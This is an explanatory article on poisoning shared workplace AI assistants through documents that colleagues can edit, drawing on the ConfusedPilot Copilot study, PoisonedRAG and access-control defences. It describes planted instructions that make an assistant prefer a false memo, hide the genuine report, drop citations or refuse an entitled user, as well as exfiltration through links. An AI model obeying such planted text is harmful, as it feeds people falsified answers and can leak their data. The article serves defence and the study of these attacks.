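# How One User's Planted Content Corrupts a Shared Workplace AI Assistant, and What Organisations Can Do

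## How a workplace assistant draws on shared documents

A workplace AI assistant answers employees' questions from their organisation's own files, emails, chat messages and wiki pages. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs inside Word, Teams, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, and assistants sold by Slack, Notion and Atlassian. Many people can add to the material these assistants search, so what one person adds can change the answers colleagues get.

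In an invented clothing firm, the sales division keeps its documents on a site in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing files. Alice, a regional manager, writes the quarterly sales memo and saves it there. Bob, the sales director, can read everything on the site. So can Eve, a junior saleswoman in Alice's region, who can also add and edit files. She has no access to Bob's account, mailbox or private folders. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sets its study of Copilot in a firm with these three employees, where Eve wants the firm to give up a market that is doing well.

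### From document to passage

The assistant writes its answers with a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. That training ended before Alice wrote her memo and never included the firm's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets round this by first searching for relevant passages and then having the model answer from them. According to *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), RAG lets a firm's model answer questions about private documents, stay current without retraining and, in principle, cite its sources.

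Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often about a paragraph long. A second model, the encoder, converts each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding or vector. The encoder has learned to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work also covers words with related meanings, such as "elated" and "amazed". The passages and vectors together form the shared index, the searchable store of an organisation's files, messages and pages from which the assistant draws its answers.

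Microsoft builds one such index for each tenant (one organisation's separate area within a cloud service) from the text files in SharePoint. It also builds a personal index for each user, covering their mailbox and the documents they have written, commented on or shared. New files on a site that two or more people can reach enter the tenant's index daily, while edits to a file already in the index take effect immediately. A new memo from Eve may therefore take a day to become available to the assistant, but a sentence she adds to an indexed page is available at once. Because the index holds passages, the assistant can select the paragraph containing that sentence for Bob's answer, however sound the rest of the document is.

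### From question to answer

Bob types a question: how did fleece jackets sell in the region last quarter? The encoder turns the question into a vector as well, and the search looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the product of two vectors u and v divided by their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In an invented example with two-number vectors, Bob's question is (3, 4), Alice's memo is (4, 3) and the canteen menu is (4, −3). The memo scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the menu scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

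The search then keeps the K highest-scoring passages, a step that engineers call top-K retrieval. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, write the whole procedure in two lines. For a question q, a collection D of documents D₁ to D_N, an encoder E and a similarity measure σ:

R(q, D) = Top-K { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

R is the set of retrieved passages, F the language model, P the standing instructions from the assistant's maker, and y the answer. Neither line has a term for who wrote a document or whether it is true. Mohanty and colleagues likewise write that the search brings up any text that resembles the question, accurate or not.

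Copilot's search goes somewhat beyond the formula by combining vectors with keyword matching and using signals about the user and the people close to him, which may well favour a colleague's file over a stranger's. Outside developers can also search the index through a Microsoft interface that returns passages from at most 25 documents per request. Microsoft advises them to send every passage to their language model. The sample question in Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data*, the reference page for that interface, is how to set up a corporate VPN. The best passage scores 0.84, and the best passage from a second file on the subject scores 0.76. The interface returns each passage's text and the address of its file, but includes the author's name and the document's title only if the developer asks for them.

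Eve needs no special tool to get her memo into the K documents retrieved. Her false memo about fleece jacket sales resembles Bob's question for the same reason that Alice's true memo does. Mohanty and colleagues explain that an attacker who wants more certainty can build the document from two parts, one that makes it resemble the expected question and one that states the false answer.

Bob should not receive passages from files he isn't allowed to read, such as payroll records or another director's drafts. Permission trimming prevents this by removing those files from his search results. Microsoft limits Copilot to data that the signed-in user has permission to open. A single switch, Work IQ, now controls whether Copilot may consult work content at all, and the same limit applies whenever the switch is on.

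Firms that build their own assistants have to filter results by each user's permissions themselves. *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, a guide to Microsoft's search service, describes copying each document's permissions into the index along with its text and checking them against the user's identity when a question arrives. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) applies the same method to SharePoint, storing the permissions in separate index fields. Because the filter uses a copy of the permissions, a person whose access has been withdrawn can still receive passages from a document until the indexing software refreshes that copy.

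Trimming checks whether Bob may read a passage, and Bob may read the whole sales site, so Eve's passage stays in.

The assistant then adds the surviving passages to Bob's question and sends the result to the language model, a step Microsoft calls grounding. After the model writes its answer, Copilot accesses the firm's data again for final processing and shows Bob the text with links to its sources. He may read that jacket sales fell, with a link to a file on his own division's site. Eve did not need access to Bob's account, because she had permission to write the content and he had permission to read it.

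### False content and hidden instructions

A poisoned document is a file, email, message or page that someone writes to distort an assistant's answers. It can carry false content, hidden instructions or both. For example, Eve falsely reports that jacket revenue in the northern region fell by 65 per cent, when Alice recorded a rise of 65 per cent. A model that summarises Eve's document accurately will repeat the false figure.

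Eve can hide instructions to the assistant in a shared document, for example to leave other documents out of its answer. She might put them in type that a human reader will never see. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for this technique. The attack is indirect because the attacker places the instructions in material that the model reads instead of typing them into the assistant. The model then follows them as if the user had given them.

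*DenialRAG* (2026) also distinguishes false content from planted instructions. It lists company wikis and shared documentation among the entry points for false content, and notes that the attacker needs no access to the model, its standing instructions or the search software. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that looks for commands will miss a false revenue figure, while a comparison with Alice's memo will miss an instruction that makes no factual claim. When RoyChowdhury and colleagues planted only a false memo, Copilot presented both versions with links to each. Alice's version disappeared only when they added instructions.

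A language model can follow an instruction it finds in a sales memo because it receives the maker's standing instructions, Bob's question, Alice's memo and Eve's memo as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Makers tag the parts so that the model can tell the user's words from retrieved material, which should inform the answer but carry no authority. The tags help less than one would hope. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representation of a text's source depends more on how the text sounds than on its tag.

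In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely, because a database handles commands and data differently and a well-written query keeps them separate. A language model only predicts the next token, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of that kind.

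A planted instruction does not always work. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, stresses in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that these systems do not do exactly the same thing every time. A warning in the assistant's standing instructions can lower the odds that it obeys the planted text, but nobody can list all the ways an attacker might phrase that text.

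### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler that overwrote a company's billing records. A user who did not have permission to write to that file had named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. Hardy traced the fault to "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the compiler itself, which the compiler had no way to keep apart.

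RoyChowdhury and colleagues apply the idea to Copilot. When Bob asks his question, the assistant uses Bob's reading rights, but part of the text that influences it comes from Eve. If her passage contains an instruction, the comparison is exact, because the assistant may then use Bob's access as she directs. If it contains a false sales figure, the comparison is looser, because Eve exploits only Bob's trust in the assistant, not his access rights.

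Hardy's remedy was to tie authority to each request. A user who wanted debugging output in a certain file would give the compiler both the file's name and the right to write to it, and the compiler would use only that right to write the output. David C argues that such a remedy cannot be applied inside a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to limit what the assistant can do once an attacker has confused it.

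### Where the bad text comes from

Bad text can enter the index from four sources:

- A malicious insider, such as Eve, uses rights that the firm gave her. RoyChowdhury and colleagues observed in 2024 that the sellers of these assistants concentrated on attacks from outside the organisation.
- Someone steals an account. Whoever has Eve's password can write wherever Eve can, and the file will carry her name, so its provenance (the record of who wrote a piece of content, when, and from what sources) will point to the wrong person.
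- An outsider sends a message that the system indexes. Greshake and colleagues already named email as a route in 2023. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a later case in which the security researchers of Aim Labs showed that an email from outside could steer Copilot's answers. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed it.
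- A colleague makes an honest mistake. Alice saves a draft with last year's figures, and nobody deletes it. Greshake and colleagues note that search chatbots had already repeated one another's errors with no attacker involved.

A hidden instruction is almost certainly not an honest mistake, unless the colleague pasted the text from somewhere else. A false figure is consistent with all four explanations.

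### What data theft requires

An attacker who wants to obtain Bob's confidential files, not just mislead him, needs more than a planted passage. In June 2025, Willison described three conditions that he called the "lethal trifecta": the assistant has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it has an outward channel, meaning a link, an image address or an email it sends that could carry the data out.

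Bob's assistant meets the first condition because it is designed to read what Bob can read. Eve's memo or a stranger's email meets the second. If there is also a way to send data out, the planted instruction can direct the assistant to look up confidential information and put it in the address of a link or image. When Bob clicks the link, or his screen loads the image automatically, the request sends the data to the attacker's server.

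Willison has collected dozens of such attacks on commercial products, most of them reported by researchers, and finds that vendors usually fixed them by closing the outward channel. That stops the theft, but the model still reads whatever the attacker planted. Eve's false sales memo can cause harm without private data or an outward channel, as soon as the assistant reads it and Bob believes the answer.

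## Mapping who can write what the assistant reads

Eve has edit rights so that she can upload price lists and correct contact details. Nobody at the firm decided that she may tell the sales director how fleece jackets sold. Before the firm bought an assistant, those rights gave her little influence over Bob, who opened Alice's memo by name and knew whose figures he was reading. Now the assistant searches everything Bob can open, and no step, including permission trimming, checks whether a passage's author has the authority to answer his question.

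According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a firm that deploys retrieval becomes responsible for governing a collection of documents "written by other people for other purposes". A brainstorming page, an abandoned draft budget and a trainee's practice report were harmless until software began passing them to a model as evidence.

### Who may read and who may influence

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (who may learn something) from integrity (who may change it or influence the people who rely on it). Each has a classic model from the 1970s.

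Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out the confidentiality model at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Every person or program s has a clearance c(s), and every document d has a classification c(d), on a scale that runs from public to top secret. In its usual form the model has two rules:

s may read d only if c(s) ≥ c(d)

s may write to d only if c(s) ≤ c(d)

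The write rule stops someone who has read a secret from copying it into a public file. It also lets Eve, who has the lowest clearance, add text to board papers she may not open, because the model protects only secrecy. SharePoint instead keeps a list of readers and editors for each site or file, but permission trimming checks only who can read.

Kenneth Biba turned the rules round in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His levels, i(s) and i(d), express how far others may rely on a person or a document. The strict version runs:

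s may read d only if i(s) ≤ i(d)

s may write to d only if i(s) ≥ i(d)

Suppose the clothing firm assigns integrity level 2 to Alice's memo and Bob's planning work, and level 1 to Eve and her memo. Bob may not use Eve's memo for planning, because its level is lower than that of the planning work, and Eve may not edit Alice's memo. Bell and LaPadula's rules would let Bob read both memos.

Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes on access control, points out that nobody can leak a secret without first reading it, but anyone can introduce unreliable information without reading anything. Cutting Eve's reading rights therefore limits what she can steal but does little to limit what she can plant. In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' 2024 tests of Copilot, the planted file worked even though the attacker had no rights over the victim's other documents. They also varied how many of 500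 genuine documents on the subject the attacker could open. With access to all 500, five planted files changed Copilot's answer after 336 seconds. With access to 250, the change took 587 seconds, a delay of about four minutes, which is too short to offer any protection.

Few offices could live with strict integrity rules, since a sales director has to read what junior staff write. Biba's report also offered a gentler version, the low-water mark, in which a person or program may read anything but drops to the level of the least reliable thing it has read:

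i(s) becomes min(i(s), i(d))

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, apply this to assistants that can act as well as answer. When the model reads untrusted text, its level falls, and it can no longer authorise a consequential action unless a trusted channel endorses that action. Under such a rule, Bob's assistant could summarise Eve's memo but couldn't then cancel the warehouse's jacket order without that endorsement. Software that enforces such rules outside the model is an example of information flow control, which labels data by source and limits what that data may influence.

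The scheme does little to solve Bob's problem. Narisetty and colleagues address harmful actions and class harmful statements as a separate kind of failure, but Bob cancels the order himself because he believes the assistant's answer. They also treat every retrieved document as untrusted, so Alice's memo and Eve's would carry the same label. The labels can also be wrong. If Bob pastes a paragraph of Eve's memo into his question, the system will label it as his own words. To tell Alice's figures from Eve's, the firm needs to know who can write to each source the assistant reads.

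### Write exposure

A user's write exposure is the number of distinct people who can write to at least one document that the user can read. If R(u) is the set of documents that user u can read and the assistant can search, and W(d) is the set of people who can write to document d, then

exposure(u) = | ⋃ W(d) |, taken over every d in R(u)

The union sign means that each person counts once, however many documents they can edit.

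An analyst in a hypothetical firm of 1,000 people can read 300 finance files, which the same six people can edit. She can also read the all-staff sites, a wiki and some news pages, which all 1,000 employees can edit. The six finance editors are among the 1,000, so her exposure is 1,000 people. When she asks the assistant for last quarter's travel spending, any colleague could have written a passage that looks like the answer.

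Now the firm limits her finance questions to the 300 files. For those questions, her exposure falls from 1,000 accounts to 6. This reduces the risk from stolen accounts as well as from malicious colleagues. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a one in a thousand chance of being stolen during a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 1,000 accounts is stolen is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For six accounts it is 1 − 0.999⁶, or about 0.6 per cent.

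With the narrower search, the analyst misses some answers. The finance files show that travel spending rose by a third, but the reason, a sales conference that moved to another city, may appear only on the events team's wiki page. The all-staff site may hold the expenses policy and the announcement of a cost-centre merger that made this year's figures impossible to compare with last year's. The firm can reduce this loss by offering a wider search as a separate step and showing its results apart from the finance answer, so that she knows which passages came from pages anyone can edit.

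The restriction doesn't remove the six, either. One of them may be dishonest, and together they probably make most of the accidental mistakes in the finance files. Write exposure counts how many people could plant something. It doesn't measure how likely any of them is to do so, or whether the search would retrieve what they planted.

The count also doesn't fall in proportion to the number of sites the firm locks down. If the firm has twelve all-staff sites and closes eleven of them to general editing, the analyst's exposure is still 1,000, because a single open page is enough. The count also covers only the documents that exist today. In the tests by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, Eve wrote a new file and shared it with Alice and Bob, without editing anything of Alice's. Any employee who can share a file with the analyst can join her list of writers in the same way. Email exposes her to even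 more people, since anyone who has her address can put text in her mailbox. Limiting the sources addresses all of these problems, because a newly shared file or an email falls outside the 300, provided that the six also control who can add files to the finance library.

### What a permission filter does

Permissions do a great deal to protect confidentiality, as an experiment from May 2026 shows. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) built a test in which three departments (finance, engineering and legal), which they call tenants, shared one system. Each department had 100 synthetic documents of about 512 tokens, on partly overlapping subjects. Both researchers work at the software company Red Hat and tested their own design in the open-source framework OGX.

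They ran the system in four configurations. The search either had a gate that limited results to what the asker's department was entitled to see, or had no gate. The software that passes material between the search and the model ran either on the user's side or on the server. Each configuration received 300 authorised questions, 300 cross-department probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents, and 90 injection probes, in which the asker typed instructions meant to bypass the restrictions, for example by posing as someone else. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned even one passage the asker had no right to see.

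Without the gate, 98 to 100 per cent of the cross-department probes leaked. Of the 90 injection probes, 72 leaked when the software ran on the user's side and 56 when it ran on the server. With the gate, nothing leaked in either arrangement. The injection probes leaked less often than the plain cross-department questions, which suggests that the planted commands contributed little. Arceo and Narsing attribute those leaks to ordinary retrieval, which ranks passages by relevance regardless of who is asking. The gate works however the question is worded, because the forbidden passages never reach the model. It added about 19 milliseconds to each search, while the model took several seconds to answer.

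They still recommend running the gate on the server. A gate on the user's side works only if the user's software calls the gated search, and someone who tampers with that software can call an ungated one.

A firm could tell the model who may see what instead of relying on a filter in the search software. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with database questions, giving each model the asker's permissions and having it answer or refuse. On the harder of the two question sets, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 76 per cent of the forbidden requests. Adding a second step that only checked the drafted query raised the figure to 95 per cent. These were small models, and the best models of 2026 would very likely do better, but they would still have to interpret the policy afresh for every question, which a filter does not.

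The filter has to act during the search, though, and the same is true for the analyst's 300 files. Some search software picks the best-matching passages from the whole index and only then removes those that fail the filter. Arceo and Narsing found that this stayed secure but became useless as the index grew. With 100 passages in the index, the top five results included everything they should have, but with 50,000 they included only 0.2 per cent of it, because other departments' passages had taken up the places. Arceo and Narsing report no such loss with search engines that filter while they search, and advise firms to use one.

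None of this tests a poisoned document. The hostile text in the experiment came from the person asking, and all 300 documents were genuine. Suppose one of the finance staff had written a false forecast into the finance collection. A finance user may read it, so the gate would have returned it, and the leakage rate would still have been zero, since nothing would have leaked. Arceo and Narsing write the condition for secure retrieval as follows, for a user u, a question q, a document d, a relevance threshold θ and a policy P:

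relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

To protect the answer as well, a firm would need a further condition. For instance, it could require that everyone who can write to d belongs to T(q), the set of people it accepts as authorities on q. For the analyst's finance questions, T(q) is the six editors.

The gate helps a little against planted text, because only people who could write to the finance documents could influence a finance user's answers. Without it, her search also took in whatever engineering and legal staff had written.

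Research on these systems has tended to focus on leakage. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and sorted the risks into leakage and adversarial manipulation, which includes poisoned data. They treat manipulation mainly as a means to leakage, which makes sense in a review about privacy. But a security team that worked only from their list of leaks would miss Eve's memo, because it discloses nothing.

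### Conversations with several participants

Permission trimming usually considers only the person who typed the question, but the answer often goes to others too. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025, all at Microsoft) describes an email assistant that drafts a reply to an outsider's message. The message contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue. The assistant finds the figure in the recipient's mailbox, which it may search on her behalf, and encodes it in the draft as the date of a proposed meeting. She sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it to the outsider.

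Every permission check in this story passes, because the recipient is entitled to the revenue figure. The person who isn't entitled to it is the outsider who reads her reply. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose participant-aware access control: the system may give the model a document only if every participant in the exchange can read it. For participants p₁ to pₙ, the permitted material is the intersection of what each can read:

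R(p₁) ∩ R(p₂) ∩ … ∩ R(pₙ)

The participants in a reply are the sender, the recipient and anyone copied in. In a co-written document, they are everyone who can read it. If the assistant needs material that some participants can't access, it must ask for the user's explicit consent when she reviews the draft, and leave the material out when it sends messages by itself.

The intersection rule is valuable because it doesn't depend on spotting the hidden instruction. Filters that look for hostile text miss some of it, and a filter on outgoing text would have to recognise a revenue figure disguised as a date. Under the rule, the instruction can still reach the model, but the model has no access to confidential material it could disclose. Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to models that a firm trains further on its own files. A user gets access to such a model only if she is allowed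 to read every document in its training data. They report that Microsoft's Copilot Tuning uses this part of the scheme, but they don't report any deployment of the rule for email or shared writing.

They also acknowledge that the permission lists can be wrong, and the rule enforces whatever the lists contain. Consent may also be a weak point, since a busy user who sees the same request ten times a day will probably stop reading it.

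The rule can even weaken integrity, because pages that everyone can read are often pages that everyone can edit. Suppose the analyst writes a report with a colleague from marketing, who can't open the finance files. The 300 files drop out of the intersection, and the all-staff sites, which both can read, stay in. No finance figure can leak to marketing, but every passage the assistant now offers the pair comes from pages that 1,000 people can edit, and none comes from the six people whose word should settle a finance question.

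### The case for better permissions

Permissions still matter in defending against planted text. On the website for their study, RoyChowdhury and colleagues say the main cause of the problem is the "improper setup of access control and data security mechanisms". In their paper, they describe such mistakes as very common in companies with thousands of employees. One of the team, Mohit Tiwari, is also chief executive of Symmetry Systems, a data-security company, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but it is plausible. Many firms gave whole departments edit rights years ago because it was easier, and each of those rights now gives someone a way to influence the assistant's answers.

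The paper also blames models that can't separate instructions from data and indexes that lag behind the files. In its main example, nobody had set a permission wrongly. Eve was allowed to create a sales document and share it with her managers, as most employees are. With tighter edit rights, fewer people could do what she did, but someone whose job includes write access still could. According to the site, a perfect hierarchy of access is also very hard to build, and security specialists were working on that problem long before AI assistants existed.

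### The audit

An audit of write access starts with a list of the sources that the assistant searches. This list should come from the assistant's settings, because a map of the firm's file storage will leave out mailboxes, chats, meeting transcripts and connections to outside services. A firm that built its own assistant should also include the index. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that early releases of several vector databases, which store the passages and their embeddings, had no authentication. It describes this as a risk to confidentiality, but anyone who can write to such a database can insert a passage that appears in no document library.

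The next step is to find broad edit rights. Groups have to be expanded into their members, because a site that lists one editor may have 1,000 if that editor is a group of all staff. The search also has to cover links that let anyone in the firm edit a file, rights that a folder passes down to everything inside it, and people who left a project but kept their access. It has to include software accounts too, because if a web form writes its entries into a spreadsheet, everyone who can fill in the form can write to the spreadsheet.

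Outsiders can also reach some sources, such as sites shared with suppliers, guest accounts, mailboxes and support tickets. These are best kept in a separate column, because the number of possible writers may be unlimited and the firm has no employment contract with any of them.

The last step is to rank the sources by the decisions that rest on them. Sorting by the number of writers alone would put the canteen menu near the top. For the analyst's firm the ranking might begin and end like this:

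| Source | Who can write to it | Decision that rests on it | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page with suppliers' bank details | 1,000 staff | Where to send payments | Moves it to the finance library |
| Project site shared with a supplier | 40 staff, 25 supplier employees | Which invoices to approve | Keeps it out of finance answers |
| Finance library | 6 staff | Budgets and forecasts | Keeps it, and protects the six accounts |
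| Canteen and social pages | 1,000 staff | Where to have lunch | Leaves it alone |

SharePoint administrators can get part of this list from Microsoft's data access governance reports, which in 2025 identified sites with many sharing links or with content open to all employees. Microsoft built these reports to find oversharing, meaning files that too many people can read. An administrator worried about planted text also has to separate the links that allow editing from those that allow only viewing.

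Microsoft also offered two ways to keep sites out of answers. Restricted Content Discovery hides a chosen site from Copilot and organisation-wide search without changing who can open it. Restricted SharePoint Search limits Copilot and organisation-wide search to an approved list of up to 100 sites. As Microsoft described them in 2025, both settings still let Copilot use files that the person asking had recently worked with, and the approved list did not block files that a colleague had shared with that person directly. Copilot could therefore still use a memo that Eve had shared with Bob when answering him, even if the firm had left her site off the list.

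## Testing what one planted document does to colleagues' answers

A memo that Eve shares with Bob can reach his assistant even after the firm has narrowed the search, so the firm needs to know what the memo does there. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Copilot for Microsoft 365, with the files in SharePoint. To imitate a large company's storage, they took text from HotpotQA, a public set of questions and Wikipedia passages for testing question answering, and saved it as files in 500 folders of up to 1,000 files each. They then added genuine and false documents on the subject they wanted to ask about.

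The attacker can only store a file on the company's drive and share it. She doesn't type anything into Bob's chat, change the model, take over an account or raise her own access rights.

### A false report on its own

Alice's report put fleece jacket revenue in the north at $11.1 million and announced an expansion into the east. Eve's imitation put that revenue at $1.1 million, changed the 65 per cent rise to a fall, and said the firm would close its sales operations in the region. The imitation contained no instructions to the assistant.

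When Bob asked about jacket sales, Copilot presented and linked to both reports. RoyChowdhury and colleagues count this attempt as a failure, because Bob would probably notice the conflict and somebody would question Eve's file. That is a reasonable judgement about a sales director who reads the whole answer, but Copilot put the false report first and didn't indicate which one was right.

### What added instructions changed

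The researchers then added a sentence or two of instructions to the false report. The first instruction told the assistant to prefer this file to all others. Copilot now reported only the fall in sales and the planned closure, and no longer mentioned the conflict or Alice's report. The position of the instruction within the file made no difference.

That answer still linked to Eve's file, so Bob could have opened it and seen her name. A further instruction removed the link, leaving Bob with an unsourced figure that he may take for the assistant's general knowledge. He could refuse to believe any answer without a link, but then Eve could make the assistant useless to him on any subject she chooses.

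In another version, the planted file included a warning that its contents were confidential. Copilot refused to answer Bob, citing its security policy, although he was entitled to read Alice's report. According to RoyChowdhury and colleagues, the model applied the warning to everything it had received on the subject. Bob can notice this attack more easily than a false figure because he gets no answer, but nothing shows him that Eve's file is the cause.

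Two more tests exploited the delay between changing a file and updating the index. In one, Eve deleted her false report, but for a short time Copilot kept giving its contents, with a link that led to an error page. The reply printed in the paper names Alice as the author, and RoyChowdhury and colleagues confirm on the project's website that an attacker can have false information attributed to somebody else.

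In the other deletion test, the owner of a confidential file shares it by mistake, notices and deletes it. Copilot can still answer from the file for a few minutes after the deletion, so a colleague who never opened it may learn its contents. Tran and colleagues list the whole study among attacks on privacy because of this leak, but the other four attacks corrupt or block answers.

### How long the changes took

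To measure the delays, the researchers asked Copilot the same question over and over and noted when the answer changed. They varied the number of genuine documents on the subject from 100 to 500 and made the planted files equal to 1 or 10 per cent of that number. These are the shortest and longest series, in seconds:

| Effect on the answer | 1 planted, 100 genuine | 10 planted, 100 genuine | 5 planted, 500 genuine | 50 planted, 500 genuine |
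|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports suppressed | 74 | 84 | 336 | 406 |
| Citations removed | 213 | 262 | 623 | 687 |
| Question refused | 284 | 374 | 672 | 712 |
| Citations removed, once suppression had worked | 38 | 43 | 87 | 107 |
| Question refused, once suppression had worked | 57 | 62 | 104 | 138 |

Planting ten times as many files made the attack slower. RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the time Copilot needs to index and retrieve more files, which is plausible, though nobody outside Microsoft can check it. If so, the delays reflect how fast the system takes in new material, and the 406 seconds are not a sign of resistance to the attack. The last two rows fit the same explanation if the index already held the planted material when the researchers started the next attack.

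The delay also depended on what Eve could read. Limiting her to half of the 500 genuine documents lengthened it by four minutes with five planted files and by three and a half minutes with 50 (615 seconds instead of 406). The paper does not explain why, and it is not obvious how Eve's reading rights would affect a search made for Bob. Perhaps Copilot ranks a file higher when its author and the person asking share more work, but that is a guess.

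Deleted text remained usable for about three minutes at most. Eve's false figures stayed in Copilot's answers for about 42 seconds after she deleted the file, and for about 74 seconds if she kept the file and removed only the text. The confidential material lasted longer, 164 seconds after the file was deleted and 183 seconds after only the text was removed. When the researchers asked Copilot to write a new document instead of a chat reply, it could not use a deleted file at all. If only the text was removed, the false figures remained usable for 39 seconds and the confidential material for 143 seconds.

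An attacker who relies on these windows has to know when Bob will ask. But the harm can outlast the window if Bob pastes the answer into a presentation that the assistant later indexes.

### How far the results reach

The study records when an answer changed but gives no success rates, and a firm cannot work out its risk from timing alone. The researchers list ten phrasings they tried for the three attacks with instructions, but not how often each one worked. They also never tested a single planted file among more than 100 genuine ones, so the study doesn't show whether one file could still change answers in a larger collection.

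The printed replies raise a further doubt, because those that repeat Eve's claims don't use her figures. Her report gave revenues of $1.1 million, $4.1 million and $5.3 million for the three regions, but these replies all combine her word "down" with Alice's amounts ($11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million). Copilot may have blended the two reports, or somebody may have made a mistake in preparing the paper. If Copilot did blend them, the genuine report was still influencing an answer that didn't mention it. The deletion test has a similar inconsistency. The false report printed for it contains no instructions, and the printed reply leaves out Alice's version, but the same report without instructions had earlier produced both versions.

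Symmetry Systems, which Mohit Tiwari heads, published Claude Mandy's account of the study in November 2024. Mandy reports that Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the attack at the DEF CON security conference, but he doesn't mention a fix or say that Microsoft confirmed any particular findings. RoyChowdhury and colleagues say on the project's website that they saw the same problem in systems built on LLaMA, Vicuna and OpenAI models, but they give no figures.

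Copilot has changed since then. Microsoft now says that its index adds new files on shared sites daily, which doesn't match a delay of 74 seconds. The company also continues to repair security flaws in the product. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it fixed a critical flaw, CVE-2026-42824, that let an attacker steal mail and files after one click on a link, though that flaw has little to do with planted sales reports. The 2024 experiment shows that a single shared file could take over an answer in a commercial product. Each firm has to measure whether one still can, and how often.

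### Two conditions for a successful attack

The failed attempt and the successful ones differ in a way that researchers have since written as a formula. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, describe what every poisoning attack on such a system has to achieve. Their own subject is tracing, after the event, which stored text caused a false answer. For a question q, a false answer t, a collection D and a planted text h, the attacker looks for the h that solves

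max over h of P( t | q, R(D ∪ {h}, K) )

subject to

R(D ∪ {h}, K) = the set S of K texts from D ∪ {h} with the largest Σ sim(E(q), E(s)), summed over s in S

P is the probability that the language model gives the false answer t, given the question and the retrieved texts. D ∪ {h} is the collection with the planted text added. The constraint describes the ordinary top-K search.

The constraint expresses the retrieval condition, that h must be among those K texts to have any effect. The quantity to maximise expresses the generation condition, that h, once retrieved, must lead the model to t. Eve's plain false report met the first condition but only half met the second, because Copilot repeated her claim next to Alice's.

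Suppose K is 3 and the three best genuine passages score 0.96, 0.91 and 0.88. Eve's passage scores 0.90, so it takes third place and pushes out the passage with 0.88. The model then receives two genuine passages and one false one. If Eve planted three passages that all scored above 0.96, the model would receive no genuine passages.

The two conditions also divide the success rate into two parts:

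success rate = (share of questions for which the search retrieves h) × (share of those for which the model then answers t)

If the search finds the planted passage for 40 of 50 questions and the model gives the false answer for 10 of those 40, the overall rate of false answers is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 per cent. Restricting the sources reduces how often the search finds the passage, while a model that handles conflicting evidence better gives the false answer less often when the passage is found.

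### PoisonedRAG, the laboratory baseline

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured the success rates that the Copilot study lacks, though on their own system. They used three public question sets, each with a collection of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set. For each question, they had GPT-4 invent a false answer and write five short passages supporting it. The system retrieved five texts per question. The attacker couldn't see the collection or query the search software or the model.

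With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the false answer appeared for 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions in the three sets. Seven other models gave similar results. Those figures are now history, since the models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and others of that generation) date from before 2025, but the comparisons among different planted texts still explain a good deal. On the first question set, Natural Questions, they came out as follows:

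| Planted text | Planted share of retrieved texts | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself, repeated | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless characters tuned to the search | 99% | 1% |
| Characters tuned to the model only | 0% | 2% |
| False passage with no added match to the question | 48% | 69% |
| False passage that also matches the question | 96% | 97% |

The first three rows show that a text which meets only one condition has almost no effect. The fourth row should worry an office most, because it describes a colleague who writes something false in ordinary prose, using no technique. Such passages filled about half the retrieved places and still produced the false answer for 69 per cent of questions. On HotpotQA the figure was 100 per cent, because the false passages already resembled the questions closely enough to be retrieved.

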